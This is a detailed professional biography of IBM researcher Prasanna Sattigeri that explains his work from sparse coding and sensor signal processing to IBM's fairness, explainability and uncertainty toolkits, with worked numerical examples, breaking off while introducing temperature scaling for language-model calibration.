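# Prasanna Sattigeri: a professional biography, from signal processing to trustworthy AI at IBM Research

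## Signal processing at Arizona State and a year at Yelp, 2008 to 2015

Prasanna Sattigeri is a Principal Research Scientist at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. He works on what IBM calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI systems that are accurate, fair, explainable and robust, and that report their uncertainty. He helped build several of IBM's open-source toolkits in this area and later led research on Granite Guardian, a set of models that flag risky language-model prompts and responses.

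On his website, Sattigeri dates his Bachelor of Technology in electronics engineering to April 2008 and gives the institution only as "National Institute of Technology, India", a name shared by a group of public engineering colleges. He became a research assistant at Arizona State University in January 2009 and received his doctorate in electrical engineering there in 2014 under Andreas Spanias, who works on signal processing. For more than two of those years he was also a teaching assistant for the signals and systems course, with around 400 students. The newer *Curriculum Vitae* on the same site lists him as a software engineer at Yelp, the business-review company, from December 2014 to December 2015, and at IBM from that month on.

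In his dissertation, *Exploring latent structure in data: algorithms and implementations*, Sattigeri looked for methods that derive features from data without labelled examples. Features, also called a representation, are the numbers that raw data must be turned into before a model can sort recordings or pictures. Experts traditionally designed them by hand, which took time and often gave features that worked poorly on new data or tasks. Sattigeri tried the methods on sensor signals, sounds and images.

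### Finding events in silicon-pore signals

Sattigeri's sensor work began with silicon-pore sensors, in which a membrane with a single tiny pore separates two chambers of salt solution. In *Signal Processing for Biologically Inspired Sensors*, a set of slides from his Arizona State years, he explains that a current flows through the pore and drops briefly when a particle enters and blocks part of it. The particles are silica beads that carry biological molecules. A bead passing through the pore causes a "translocation event". With certain pairs of molecules, the pore stays partly blocked for a while, which is called a "trapping event".

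These drops are hard to find in a noisy recording. In *De-noising and event extraction for silicon pore sensors using matrix decomposition*, Sattigeri, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2012) cut the signal into windows of equal length and stacked them into a matrix. Most windows hold only the background current and look much alike, so the background matrix is close to low rank, meaning that combinations of a few basic columns can approximate all its columns. The events are rare, so a matrix that holds only the events is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. Suppose four windows have four readings each, and all sixteen readings show a current of 10 except one, which shows 7. The matrix is then the sum of a matrix of tens, which has rank one, and a matrix of zeros with a single −3, which is the event.

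Noise makes the split less clean, and the paper compares two ways of handling it. The first removes noise using wavelets, which break a signal into components of different scales, and then splits the matrix, allowing only drops in the sparse part. The second splits the noisy matrix directly into three parts and adds a smoothness constraint. The data were simulated, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would work on a physical pore.

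A drop can come from a single bead or from two or more that clump together and pass as one. Nobody knows beforehand how many kinds of event a recording contains, so the analysis in the slides uses a clustering method that determines the number of groups itself. On one dataset it found three, with average drops of about 213, 433 and 1,087 picoamperes.

### Ion channels, scores and false alarms

Sattigeri describes himself as the lead student researcher on a second sensor project, on ion channels, which the US National Science Foundation funded. An ion channel is a protein that forms a pore in a thin fatty membrane and switches at random between open and closed, so the current through it jumps between two levels. Certain molecules change the rhythm of the switching, and a program can detect them by recognising that change.

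The group's features recorded how a signal's power divides among frequency bands. They separated the signals well until noise crept in. The remedy of Sattigeri, Thiagarajan and colleagues, in *Robust PSD Features for Ion-Channel Signals* (2011), again relies on low rank. Consecutive stretches of one signal come from the same random process, so their features should be nearly the same, and a matrix with one column of features per stretch should have low rank. The method has three steps:

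1. Stack the features of consecutive stretches into a matrix.
2. Delete the entries that vary too much, and drop a column altogether if all of it is unreliable.
3. Fill the gaps with the values that keep the rank of the matrix as low as possible.

The third step is matrix completion. Minimising the matrix's rank directly is computationally intractable, so the method instead minimises the sum of its singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the matrix. The algorithm alternates between discarding the small singular values and moving the result back towards the entries kept in the second step.

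On simulated signals, the repaired features raised the share of correct classifications from 92.1% to 96.6%. A harder test used real channels from the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and the antibiotic ampicillin. An ordinary classifier was of little use here, because the number of channels that settle in the membrane changes between experiments and nobody can train a classifier for every case. The team built four chambers, using three as references and adding ampicillin to the fourth. They used a regression model to estimate how many channels were active in each chamber, scaled the features to match, and measured how far the test chamber's features lay from those of the references.

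That distance is a score that rises with the evidence for ampicillin. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which the team set by experiment. A noisy stretch can push the score over the threshold when no ampicillin is present. A detector's false-positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three are connected. Suppose five clean stretches score 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9, with the 9 caused by noise, and five stretches with ampicillin score 6, 8, 10, 12 and 15. A threshold of 5 catches all the ampicillin but gives one false alarm in the five clean stretches, a false-positive rate of 20%. A threshold of 9.5 gives no false alarms but misses two of the five stretches with ampicillin. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better features can reduce both. If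 the noisy stretch scored 3 instead of 9, a threshold of 5 would make no mistakes.

The matrix completion was meant to reduce false hits, which fell in the ampicillin experiment from 13.33% with the original features to 1.67% with the repaired ones. The gain is large, but the experiment may have been small. The paper gives no counts, and 8 and 1 false hits in 60 stretches would produce these percentages. It also doesn't report how often each version missed ampicillin that was present, so it is unclear whether the repaired features led to more misses.

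This kind of score ranks cases but is not a probability, so a distance twice as large does not make ampicillin twice as likely. When a model does output probabilities, calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

### Sparse coding

The rest of the dissertation depends on sparse coding, which describes a signal as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a larger dictionary. For example, if the dictionary contains the patterns (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), the signal (3,4) can be written as 3 × (1,0) + 4 × (0,1) or as 5 × (0.6,0.8). Both descriptions are exact, but the second is sparser because it uses one pattern instead of two.

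Natesan Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2013), in *Ensemble Sparse Models for Image Analysis*, with Sattigeri as third of four authors, state the general task as a minimisation. For a signal x and a dictionary D, one looks for the weights a that make

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the squared error of the description. The second adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, which sets the price of using more weight. In the example both errors are zero, so only the price differs: 7λ for the description with two patterns and 5λ for the description with one.

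A person can see the answer when there are only three patterns, but with 256, a dictionary size the paper uses, there are about 8.8 billion ways to choose five. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids searching all these combinations by choosing one pattern at a time. In each round, as described in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), the algorithm picks the pattern that correlates most strongly with the residual, the part of the signal still unexplained. It then refits the weights of all the patterns it has picked so far.

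At the start the residual is the whole signal, (3,4). Its correlation with each pattern is the sum of the products of their entries:

| Pattern | Correlation with (3,4) |
|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3 |
| (0,1) | 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 |
| (0.6,0.8) | 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 |

The algorithm picks (0.6,0.8) and gives it the weight 5. Nothing remains unexplained, so it stops after one round.

The signal (3,5) takes two rounds. The algorithm again picks the third pattern first, now with weight 5.8, which leaves a residual of (−0.48, 0.36). Of the other two patterns, (1,0) correlates more strongly with this residual, so the algorithm adds it and recomputes both weights together, getting 6.25 and −0.75, which reproduce the signal exactly. The method is called "orthogonal" because after each refit the residual is at right angles to every pattern already chosen, so adjusting the weights of those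 patterns cannot reduce it further. In practice the algorithm stops when no pattern correlates noticeably with the residual, or after a fixed number of rounds. It is a shortcut and can miss the sparsest description when a signal needs several patterns.

### From sounds to graphics processors

Sattigeri applied learned features to recordings of natural environments, where sounds overlap and hand-made features do badly. In his dissertation, Sattigeri reports that his features outperformed traditional ones, which summarise a sound's frequencies, on difficult collections of such recordings. He used them to recognise sounds and attach descriptive tags to them. Sattigeri, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2014) presented *A Scalable Feature Learning and Tag Prediction Framework for Natural Environment Sounds* at the Asilomar signal-processing conference that November, a month before Sattigeri moved to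 Yelp.

Sparse coding is slow, though, and an image consists of many small patches, each of which needs its own code. The patches can be coded independently, so the work suits a graphics processor, which runs many calculations at once. In *Implementation of a Fast Image Coding and Retrieval System Using a GPU*, Sattigeri, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2012) wrote orthogonal matching pursuit as a single program for such a chip. They used the resulting codes to search a collection for an exact copy of an image or for similar images, and reported a large speed-up over ordinary processors. The project was part of the Arizona State group's work with industry.

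The 2013 paper on ensembles instead addressed the long time it takes to learn a good dictionary. It combined many weak dictionaries, some of them just random selections of training examples. The paper proves that the best weighted combination is never worse than its best member, because one can always give that member a weight of 1 and the others 0. This guarantee assumes that one knows the true signal when setting the weights. In image restoration the true signal is unknown and the weights had to be set beforehand from training data, so the case for using the method there rests on experiments. In these, the ensembles consistently beat a single learned dictionary at recovering images from a reduced number of measurements, and did about as well as recent methods at sharpening low-resolution images.

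Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Jayaraman Thiagarajan, both at Spanias's research centre, are co-authors on nearly all these papers. Sattigeri is first author of the papers on silicon pores, matrix completion, graphics processors and sounds, which fits his own account that he led the student work on sensors. He kept publishing with both after he joined IBM. His dblp publication list, *Prasanna Sattigeri*, shows Ramamurthy as a co-author of IBM's fairness and uncertainty toolkits and of joint papers up to 2025. Thiagarajan wrote with him repeatedly between 2016 and 2020 but is not listed as a co-author of the toolkits. In 2022 the three and Spanias returned to ion channels with a paper on teaching tools.

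### Yelp

At Yelp, Sattigeri worked with reviews, search queries and photographs. He writes that he proposed methods for analysing text and images to improve search results, and built prototypes for measuring how well the company's algorithms performed once in use. One project on Yelp's engineering blog fits this description. In *How We Use Deep Learning to Classify Business Photos at Yelp*, Wei-Hong C. (2015) credits five people, including "Prasanna S.", with designing a photo classification service.

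The service sorted restaurant photos into a few classes, such as food, menus and interiors. The team trained convolutional neural networks on labelled examples collected from captions, details entered by users and paid crowdworkers. These networks also learn their features from data, but unlike the dissertation's methods, they need labels. The final classifier averaged the outputs of two networks. Yelp used it to let visitors browse photos by class and to vary the pictures at the top of a restaurant's page. In a controlled trial, users preferred the varied pictures.

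On a test set of 2,500 photos, the classifier reached 94% precision and 70% recall, meaning that 94% of the photos it placed in a class belonged there and it found 70% of the photos that did. A strict threshold typically gives this result. The test set had equal numbers of photos from each class, but the great majority of restaurant photos on Yelp show food. Even a low false-positive rate would put many food photos into a rare class such as menus, so precision for that class was probably lower on the live site than in the test.

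## Joining IBM Research and building the fairness, explanation and uncertainty toolkits, 2015 to 2022

Sattigeri joined IBM in December 2015, and his early papers there dealt with economic data. For *Understanding Innovation to Drive Sustainable Development* (2016), he, Lozano and colleagues worked with the World Economic Forum to find out what makes a country innovative.

Two of his co-authors, Kush Varshney and Aleksandra Mojsilović, became long-term collaborators. According to a biography by the science organisation Falling Walls, Varshney leads the machine learning group in IBM's Foundations of Trustworthy AI department and was a founding co-director of IBM's Science for Social Good initiative. He and Sattigeri have at least one joint paper on dblp for every year from 2016 to 2025. Mojsilović worked at the same IBM research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, and her joint papers with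 Sattigeri run from 2016 to 2024.

The Forum's innovation scores rely heavily on surveys of business leaders. The team wanted to compute a score from published statistics instead. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 462 World Bank indicators, and it accounted for 88% of the variation in the Forum's scores. They don't report in the paper whether they tested the model on data not used in training, so that figure may overstate its accuracy. They also split each prediction into the contributions of individual indicators. Kenya scored higher than Tanzania, for example, partly because of its ports and customs procedures. Such a split is a simple form of explanation, which became a main subject of Sattigeri's work.

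The paper's causal analysis is weaker. It treats an indicator as a possible cause if its past values help predict a country's later innovation scores. The data ran from 2007 to 2014, and each prediction used the previous three years, so each country had at most five years to predict. With hundreds of candidate indicators, some will fit five scores by chance.

In a second project, Sattigeri worked again with Varshney and Mojsilović, this time on retrieving targeted information during humanitarian crises. He was second of nine authors on the 2017 paper.

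### Generative models

Sattigeri's dissertation was about learning features without labels, and in 2017 he returned to that problem with generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. One type, the generative adversarial network (GAN), has a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish those images from real ones.

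Kumar, Sattigeri and Fletcher (2017), in *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs*, used a GAN to train an image classifier from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. A small change to the generator's random numbers might alter the colour of a house number without changing the digit. The classifier should then give the same answer for both pictures. The method has three steps:

1. Train an encoder that finds the random numbers corresponding to a real image.
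2. Work out the directions in which the image can change slightly and still look real.
3. Penalise the classifier when its output changes along these directions.

The first step was difficult because the encoder and generator together often reconstructed an image as one of a different class. Training the discriminator to treat these reconstructions as fakes too made such class changes rarer.

The paper tested the method on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The general smoothness penalty in the table discourages the classifier's output from changing when the input changes slightly in any direction.

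| Method | Error, house numbers, 500 labels | Error, house numbers, 1,000 labels | Error, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GAN method | 18.44% | 8.11% | 18.63% |
| With general smoothness penalty | 10.28% | 4.74% | 16.84% |
| With learned directions | 5.88% | 5.26% | 16.96% |
| With both | 4.87% | 4.39% | 16.20% |
| Temporal ensembling, a rival method | 5.12% | 4.42% | 12.16% |

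The learned directions helped most when labels were scarcest. With 1,000 labels, the simpler penalty alone did slightly better. Sattigeri writes that the work "achieved state-of-the-art on several vision tasks", but the method's lead over temporal ensembling on house numbers was smaller than the variation between training runs, and it was well behind on CIFAR-10. The authors suggest that temporal ensembling benefited there from mirrored copies of the images, a change their method cannot learn. In 2018, other researchers reported the best results among GAN-based approaches with a simpler method, in a paper also called *Semi-Supervised Learning with GANs*. Abhishek Kumar and Sattigeri are listed as equal contributors on the first page of the 2017 paper.

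With Kumar he also worked on disentangled representations, in which each number stands for one separate property of the data, such as the lighting in a photograph. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, started from the variational autoencoder. This model compresses each input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. Their version, DIP-VAE, adds a penalty to the training objective:

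λ × D(q(z), p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of the codes z across the dataset, p(z) is a distribution in which the numbers in a code are independent, D is the distance between the two, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If two numbers in the code rise and fall together across the dataset, the distance grows, so training discourages this. The method needs no labels for the properties, which is useful because, as *Latent Variable Modeling for Generative Concept Representations and Deep Generative Models* (2018) points out, most real datasets have none. Independence alone doesn't guarantee that each number means something to a person.

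### Fairness GAN

In 2018 Sattigeri applied generative models to bias. Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness GAN*, with Varshney as the last of four authors, trained a GAN to produce a fairer version of an image dataset, on which others could then train a classifier. Each generated item consists of an image and an outcome, such as "hired" or "not hired". The generator receives a protected attribute, such as gender, and tries to meet four aims:

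- The image should look real.
- The image and outcome together should look like a real pair.
- The image should still show which group the person belongs to.
- The outcome should give no clue to the group.

The last aim is meant to promote demographic parity, where every group receives favourable outcomes at the same rate. A second version applies that aim only to favourable outcomes, to promote equality of opportunity, where people who merit a favourable outcome are equally likely to get it in every group.

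The largest test used 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with a label for attractiveness standing in for a decision such as hiring. A classifier trained on the original data missed 42% of the men labelled attractive but only 12% of the women. When trained on data from the equality-of-opportunity version, it missed 44% of the men and 21% of the women. The gap narrowed from about 30 percentage points to 23, but only because the classifier got worse for women. Its overall error rose from 20% to 27%.

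The paper measures demographic parity as the difference between the groups' error rates. That difference fell from 4.5 points to 2.6. The usual measure instead compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome. The published error rates imply that the original classifier rated about 71% of women and 21% of men attractive, and the debiased one about 71% and 32%. By this measure the gap shrank from 50 points to 39, which is a real improvement but far from parity.

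One advantage of the method is that people can look at the altered images. The authors could see, for instance, that the generator had given men fuller lips and softer jawlines. They described the work as, to their knowledge, the first use of GANs for algorithmic fairness. Another method for generating fair data, *FairGAN* (2018), appeared the same month.

### AI Fairness 360

In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free Python toolkit for finding and reducing bias. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it. Four of the algorithms change the training data, two change how the model learns, and three change its predictions. The last three are useful when someone has bought a model and cannot retrain it.

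All nine algorithms take in a dataset and return a new one, so users can swap one algorithm for another or compare several. Each dataset includes the protected attributes and a record of every change. The commands are modeled on those of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Within days of the release, an outside researcher asked to add his group's algorithm.

One of the measures is disparate impact, the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the advantaged group. A value of 1 means equal rates. If a bank accepts 15 of 50 loan applicants from group A and 30 of 50 from group B, the rates are 30% and 60%, so disparate impact is 0.5.

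Reweighing, one of the algorithms that act on the training data, gives each past case a weight. The weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome that one would expect if group made no difference, divided by the actual number. The bank accepted 45 of 100 applicants overall, so one would expect 22.5 acceptances and 27.5 rejections in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
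| Weight of each accepted case | 22.5 / 15 = 1.5 | 22.5 / 30 = 0.75 |
| Weight of each rejected case | 27.5 / 35 ≈ 0.79 | 27.5 / 20 = 1.375 |
| Weighted acceptance rate | 22.5 / 50 = 45% | 22.5 / 50 = 45% |

Disparate impact in the weighted data is therefore 1. No applicant's record changes, but accepted applicants from group A and rejected ones from group B count for more when a model is trained on the data. The model's decisions can still be unequal, because the other features may differ between the groups. In tests on three public datasets, reweighing generally made classifiers fairer with little loss of accuracy. An algorithm that changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group improved fairness considerably on census data but reduced accuracy significantly. Results varied most on the smallest dataset, which had 1,000 records.

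The measures can also conflict. If the 15 and 30 accepted applicants were exactly those who would repay, the model would satisfy equality of opportunity perfectly but still have a disparate impact of 0.5. Users of the toolkit have to decide for themselves which measure fits their case.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) notes that people often praise the toolkit for its breadth. That breadth also makes it harder to use. An early design of its web demonstration asked users to choose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five measures. This overwhelmed even people who knew AI, so the team reduced the first step to picking one of three datasets. Even with the simpler demonstration, a company could misuse the full toolkit by reporting only the measure that makes its model look best.

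Bellamy and colleagues answer that users should draw on knowledge of the subject when choosing measures, and they concede that the toolkit covers only part of fairness. Its measures cover who receives which benefits but not, for example, whether people receive fair compensation for harm.

The paper lists its 18 authors alphabetically, without describing their individual contributions. The nine algorithms do not include Fairness GAN or any other method from a paper by Sattigeri, so he probably worked on other parts of the project. He writes that he contributed to its development. He gave a talk and tutorial on AI fairness at Harvard in January 2019.

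### AI Explainability 360

AI Explainability 360 followed in 2019. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) also lists its 20 authors alphabetically, but Sattigeri's research is easier to trace in this toolkit. Two of its eight methods, including DIP-VAE, and one of its two measures of explanation quality come from papers he co-wrote.

The title states the main idea, which is that different people need different explanations. The toolkit includes a decision tree of questions that leads users to a suitable method. It asks, for example, whether they want to explain data or a model, and a single decision or the model's general behaviour. The paper works through the case of a bank:

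- A loan officer checking a recommendation can look at similar past applicants, whom a method called ProtoDash selects.
- A rejected applicant can learn which changes would have led to approval, using the contrastive explanations method.
- An executive who wants to understand the whole model can study a simpler one that approximates it.

Sattigeri's other method extends contrastive explanations to complex images. It changes recognisable attributes, because a person would learn little from changes to single pixels. He and four colleagues received a US patent on this work in January 2022.

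Monotonicity, the measure from his work, starts with a blank input and restores the features that supposedly support a decision, from least to most important. If the explanation is right, the model's confidence should rise at each step. The toolkit's other measure, faithfulness, blanks out one feature at a time and checks whether blanking the more important ones lowers confidence more. Both substitute for asking people whether an explanation helps them, which the authors call the gold standard.

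Two years later, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reported on the toolkit's use. A chip manufacturer had an accurate neural network but wanted a decision tree its engineers could read. One of the toolkit's methods transferred information from the network to the tree, improving the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then tightened control of some of the factors the tree identified, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. In another company's IT division, experts found about 80% of the explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% under an earlier approach. These are the developers' accounts of unnamed clients, and the chip case had no comparison group. Sattigeri's colleagues developed the methods behind both results.

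The LF AI & Data Foundation, which supports open-source AI software, accepted the toolkit as an incubator project in September 2020. By September 2021, the toolkit offered ten explanation methods and had 26,218 downloads from Python's main package repository. IBM had also built it into a commercial product, Cloud Pak for Data.

### Uncertainty Quantification 360

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) argue in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that reporting the uncertainty of a model's predictions makes the model more transparent, as explaining them does. An explanation can show a rejected applicant which factors counted against them, but not whether the model had enough evidence to judge the case. Sattigeri was fifth of the paper's 15 authors, who came from several institutions.

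*Uncertainty Quantification 360* (Ghosh, Liao and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's third software toolkit, which includes more than ten methods for estimating uncertainty and ways to test and present the estimates. Some methods build uncertainty into the model from the start. Others work on a finished model, for example by training a second model to predict how reliable the first one's answers are. The estimates can also help developers improve a model. High uncertainty about the model may mean that it needs more data, while high uncertainty in the data may mean that the data needs to be represented better.

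The toolkit measures calibration for models that choose between classes. For models that predict a number, it checks the range given with each prediction. Suppose a model predicts the prices of ten flats and gives each a range meant to contain the true price 90% of the time. If nine prices fall inside their ranges, the ranges are about as reliable as they should be. But ranges from zero to ten million would contain every price and be useless, so the toolkit also measures the ranges' average width.

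Wider ranges contain more of the true values but are less informative, much as moving the threshold in Sattigeri's ion-channel work traded false alarms against misses. The Uncertainty Characteristics Curve, from a paper he co-wrote, assesses the trade-off between coverage and width without fixing one setting in advance. Another of his papers, written with his Arizona State colleague Jayaraman Thiagarajan, presents a method for improving an existing model's ranges.

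The authors warn that an unsuitable method can give poor estimates and mislead users, and that even an accurate estimate can mislead if presented badly. So the toolkit includes advice on choosing a method and on showing the results, from a short statement to a chart. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022) calls this guidance "a step in the right direction", but notes that technical complexity still keeps people from using such methods.

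This paper lists its seven authors alphabetically, with "equal contributions", and is the only one of the three toolkit papers that describes how the work was shared. Sattigeri also presented tutorials on the subject at two conferences in 2021. His website lists three press articles from that year, including SiliconANGLE's "IBM is teaching AI models to express how confident they are about their decisions".

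Researchers still refer to all three toolkits. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists AI Fairness 360 among the most popular of its kind, and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) names the other two among tools for assessing trustworthy AI. These mentions are weak evidence of everyday use and don't show how actively anyone maintained the software in 2025 or 2026.

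IBM gave Sattigeri an Outstanding Technical Achievement Award for trustworthy AI in 2019, followed by four Research Technical Achievement Awards. The two in 2020 were for learning with fewer labels and for efficient neural networks, and the two in 2021 were for uncertainty quantification and for accurate, robust and generalisable AI.

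## Research with MIT on uncertainty and on sharing decisions with people, 2018 to 2025

IBM and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint research laboratory, in 2017. Its joint projects pair IBM researchers with MIT professors and their groups, and the lab pays for at least part of the work.

Sattigeri's *Curriculum Vitae* lists him as a principal investigator on two of these projects, one with Gregory Wornell on "trustworthy learning with limited data" and one with David Sontag on "shared decision making". The resulting papers usually list an MIT researcher, such as Joshua Lee, Maohao Shen or Hussein Mozannar, as first author. This is common when a principal investigator directs a project, but it leaves Sattigeri's contribution to each paper unclear.

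### Learning from limited data

New tasks often have few labelled examples, and transfer learning makes up for this by reusing what a model learned on another task. In a 2019 paper, *Learning New Tricks From Old Dogs*, Lee, Sattigeri and Wornell drew on several pre-trained networks at once. The lab's profile of Sattigeri lists the paper as his top work, and the three applied for a patent on the subject.

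Sattigeri had already written a paper on a related problem, domain adaptation, in 2018 with Abhishek Kumar, his co-author on generative models. In domain adaptation, a model trained on labelled data from one source has to work on unlabelled data from another.

### Abstaining and fairness

Limited data also makes some predictions unreliable, and a model can avoid some of the harm by abstaining. In selective classification, the model decides a case only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and leaves the rest to a person, for example. The share of cases it decides is its coverage. Lower coverage should mean fewer mistakes among the cases it does decide.

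This can fail for one group while it works overall. Suppose a model judges 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 80, of which 76 right | 50, of which 25 right | 130, of which 101 right |
| Hesitant predictions | 20, of which 12 right | 50, of which 35 right | 70, of which 47 right |
| Accuracy on everyone | 88% | 60% | 74% |
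| Accuracy on confident predictions only | 95% | 50% | 78% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy from 74% to 78% but lowers accuracy in group B from 60% to 50%. This happens because high-confidence predictions are more likely than others to be correct in group A but less likely in group B. Other researchers had found such widening gaps in real datasets by 2020.

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* by training the model on features that satisfy a condition called sufficiency, which means that once the features are known, a person's group gives no further information about the outcome. Scores computed from such features can be calibrated separately for each group. They prove that precision then rises in every group as the threshold goes up.

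Training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

loss + λ × I(Y; D | Φ(X))

The second term measures how much the group D still reveals about the outcome Y once the features Φ(X) are known. It is zero under sufficiency. To estimate it, the method trains a separate predictor for each group on the shared features. It then compares the predictor for a person's own group with one for a randomly chosen group. If the features are sufficient, both should predict Y equally well.

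The team tested the method on four datasets. The table gives the gap in precision between two groups and the overall accuracy, both averaged over all levels of coverage.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.220 | 0.021 | 0.931 | 0.887 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.094 | 0.013 | 0.852 | 0.975 |
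| Online comments | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.943 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.929 | 0.934 |

The largest improvement was on census incomes, where the researchers had deliberately made the task harder by keeping only 50 of the high earners of one sex. The fairer model lost accuracy there. On the photographs and comments, an existing method that trains for the worst-off group did nearly as well, with gaps of 0.018 and 0.013. On the X-rays, that method made the gap wider than ordinary training did. The two X-ray groups were patients with and without a support device such as a chest tube, because a model can learn to treat the device as a sign of disease.

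Sufficient features don't make the groups equal. Suppose scores of 90% and 60% are accurate in both groups, but group A has ten people with each score while group B has two with 90% and eighteen with 60%. If the model accepts everyone, precision is 75% in group A and 63% in group B. If it decides only the 90% cases and leaves the rest to a person, precision is 90% in both groups, but half of group A has to wait for a person, compared with nine-tenths of group B. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that a single threshold for all groups typically cannot satisfy the common fairness criteria, including sufficiency, and works out which decision rules can.

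In *Selective Regression under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in models that predict a number. As the model abstained more, its predictions for a minority group could get worse. They proved that sufficient features help here too. If a model with such features predicts the average outcome for given feature values and abstains where outcomes vary most, its squared error falls in every group as it abstains more.

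### Evidential deep learning

Abstaining is only useful if the model's uncertainty is meaningful. Uncertainty about the model, which researchers call epistemic, should shrink as the training data grows. Uncertainty in the data, called aleatoric, should remain, because a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is still ambiguous after more training.

One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train many models and see where they disagree, which takes a lot of computation. Evidential deep learning is meant to provide a similar measure from one network in a single pass. For each input, the network produces a positive number for every class. The proportions between these numbers give the prediction, and a larger total indicates more certainty. The numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

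Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, with Sattigeri as fifth of seven authors, showed that the certainty is largely an artefact of a setting. They proved that several popular training objectives, which their inventors had justified in quite different ways, are equivalent. For these, the ideal output for an input x is

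α₀ + η(x) / λ

Here η(x) holds the true class probabilities, α₀ is usually a 1 for each class, and λ is a constant the developer picks before training. The formula does not include the amount of training data.

For an input with three possible classes whose true probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the ideal output is (81, 11, 11), a total of 103, when λ = 0.01, and (9, 2, 2), a total of 13, when λ = 0.1. The network trained with the larger λ looks far less certain, although the data are the same. For either λ, the target would be the same with a thousand training examples or a million.

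The experimental results matched the theory. When the team trained networks on more data, test accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty barely changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a fixed property of the data, changed with λ.

Evidential methods had nevertheless done well at detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. The paper attributes this to their resemblance to an existing type of detector, which trains a network to give familiar inputs a high total and unfamiliar ones a low one. In tests with the CIFAR-10 pictures and four sets of unfamiliar images, smaller values of λ always improved detection. This makes sense for a detector, because a small λ raises the total for familiar inputs, but that increase has nothing to do with how much the network has learned.

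The authors' alternative brings back the many models, at least during training:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record how much the models' predictions for each input differ.
3. Train a single network to reproduce that spread.

The final network's uncertainty did shrink as the data grew. Its advantage at detecting unfamiliar images was small on CIFAR-10. On the usual scale, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100, the new method averaged about 94.9 across the four sets of unfamiliar images, and the best older evidential method averaged 94.3. Methods that learn from many models had a clearer lead on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes. The new method requires extra training, and results improved as the team went from 5 subsets to 100.

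The critics had used the same mathematics themselves. dblp lists a 2023 paper by Shen, Sattigeri, Wornell and others on estimating uncertainty with a "Dirichlet meta-model". Other researchers had already shown in 2022 that the uncertainty of some evidential methods does not vanish with unlimited data, and *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) raised similar doubts at about the same time as Shen and colleagues. Work on the approach has continued, for instance in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), which cites the critique. Shen and colleagues still recommend evidential methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs efficiently, but not for measuring epistemic uncertainty, the kind that should shrink as a model gets more data.

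### Thermometer

Large language models are often well calibrated after their initial training on large amounts of text, but the further training that makes them follow instructions tends to make their calibration worse. Retraining a model to correct its confidence is expensive, and people use these models for tasks the developers never tested.

A cheap remedy for ordinary classifiers is temperature scaling. A model computes a raw score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score s by the same number τ, the temperature:

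probability of answer y = exp(s_y / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all answers

Suppose two answers have scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the model's confidence in the first is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. At temperature 2, the scores become 1 and 0, and confidence drops to e / (e + 1), or 0.73. The first answer still has the higher score, so the model's accuracy stays the same. If the model gets about 73% of such questions right, temperature 2 is the better choice.

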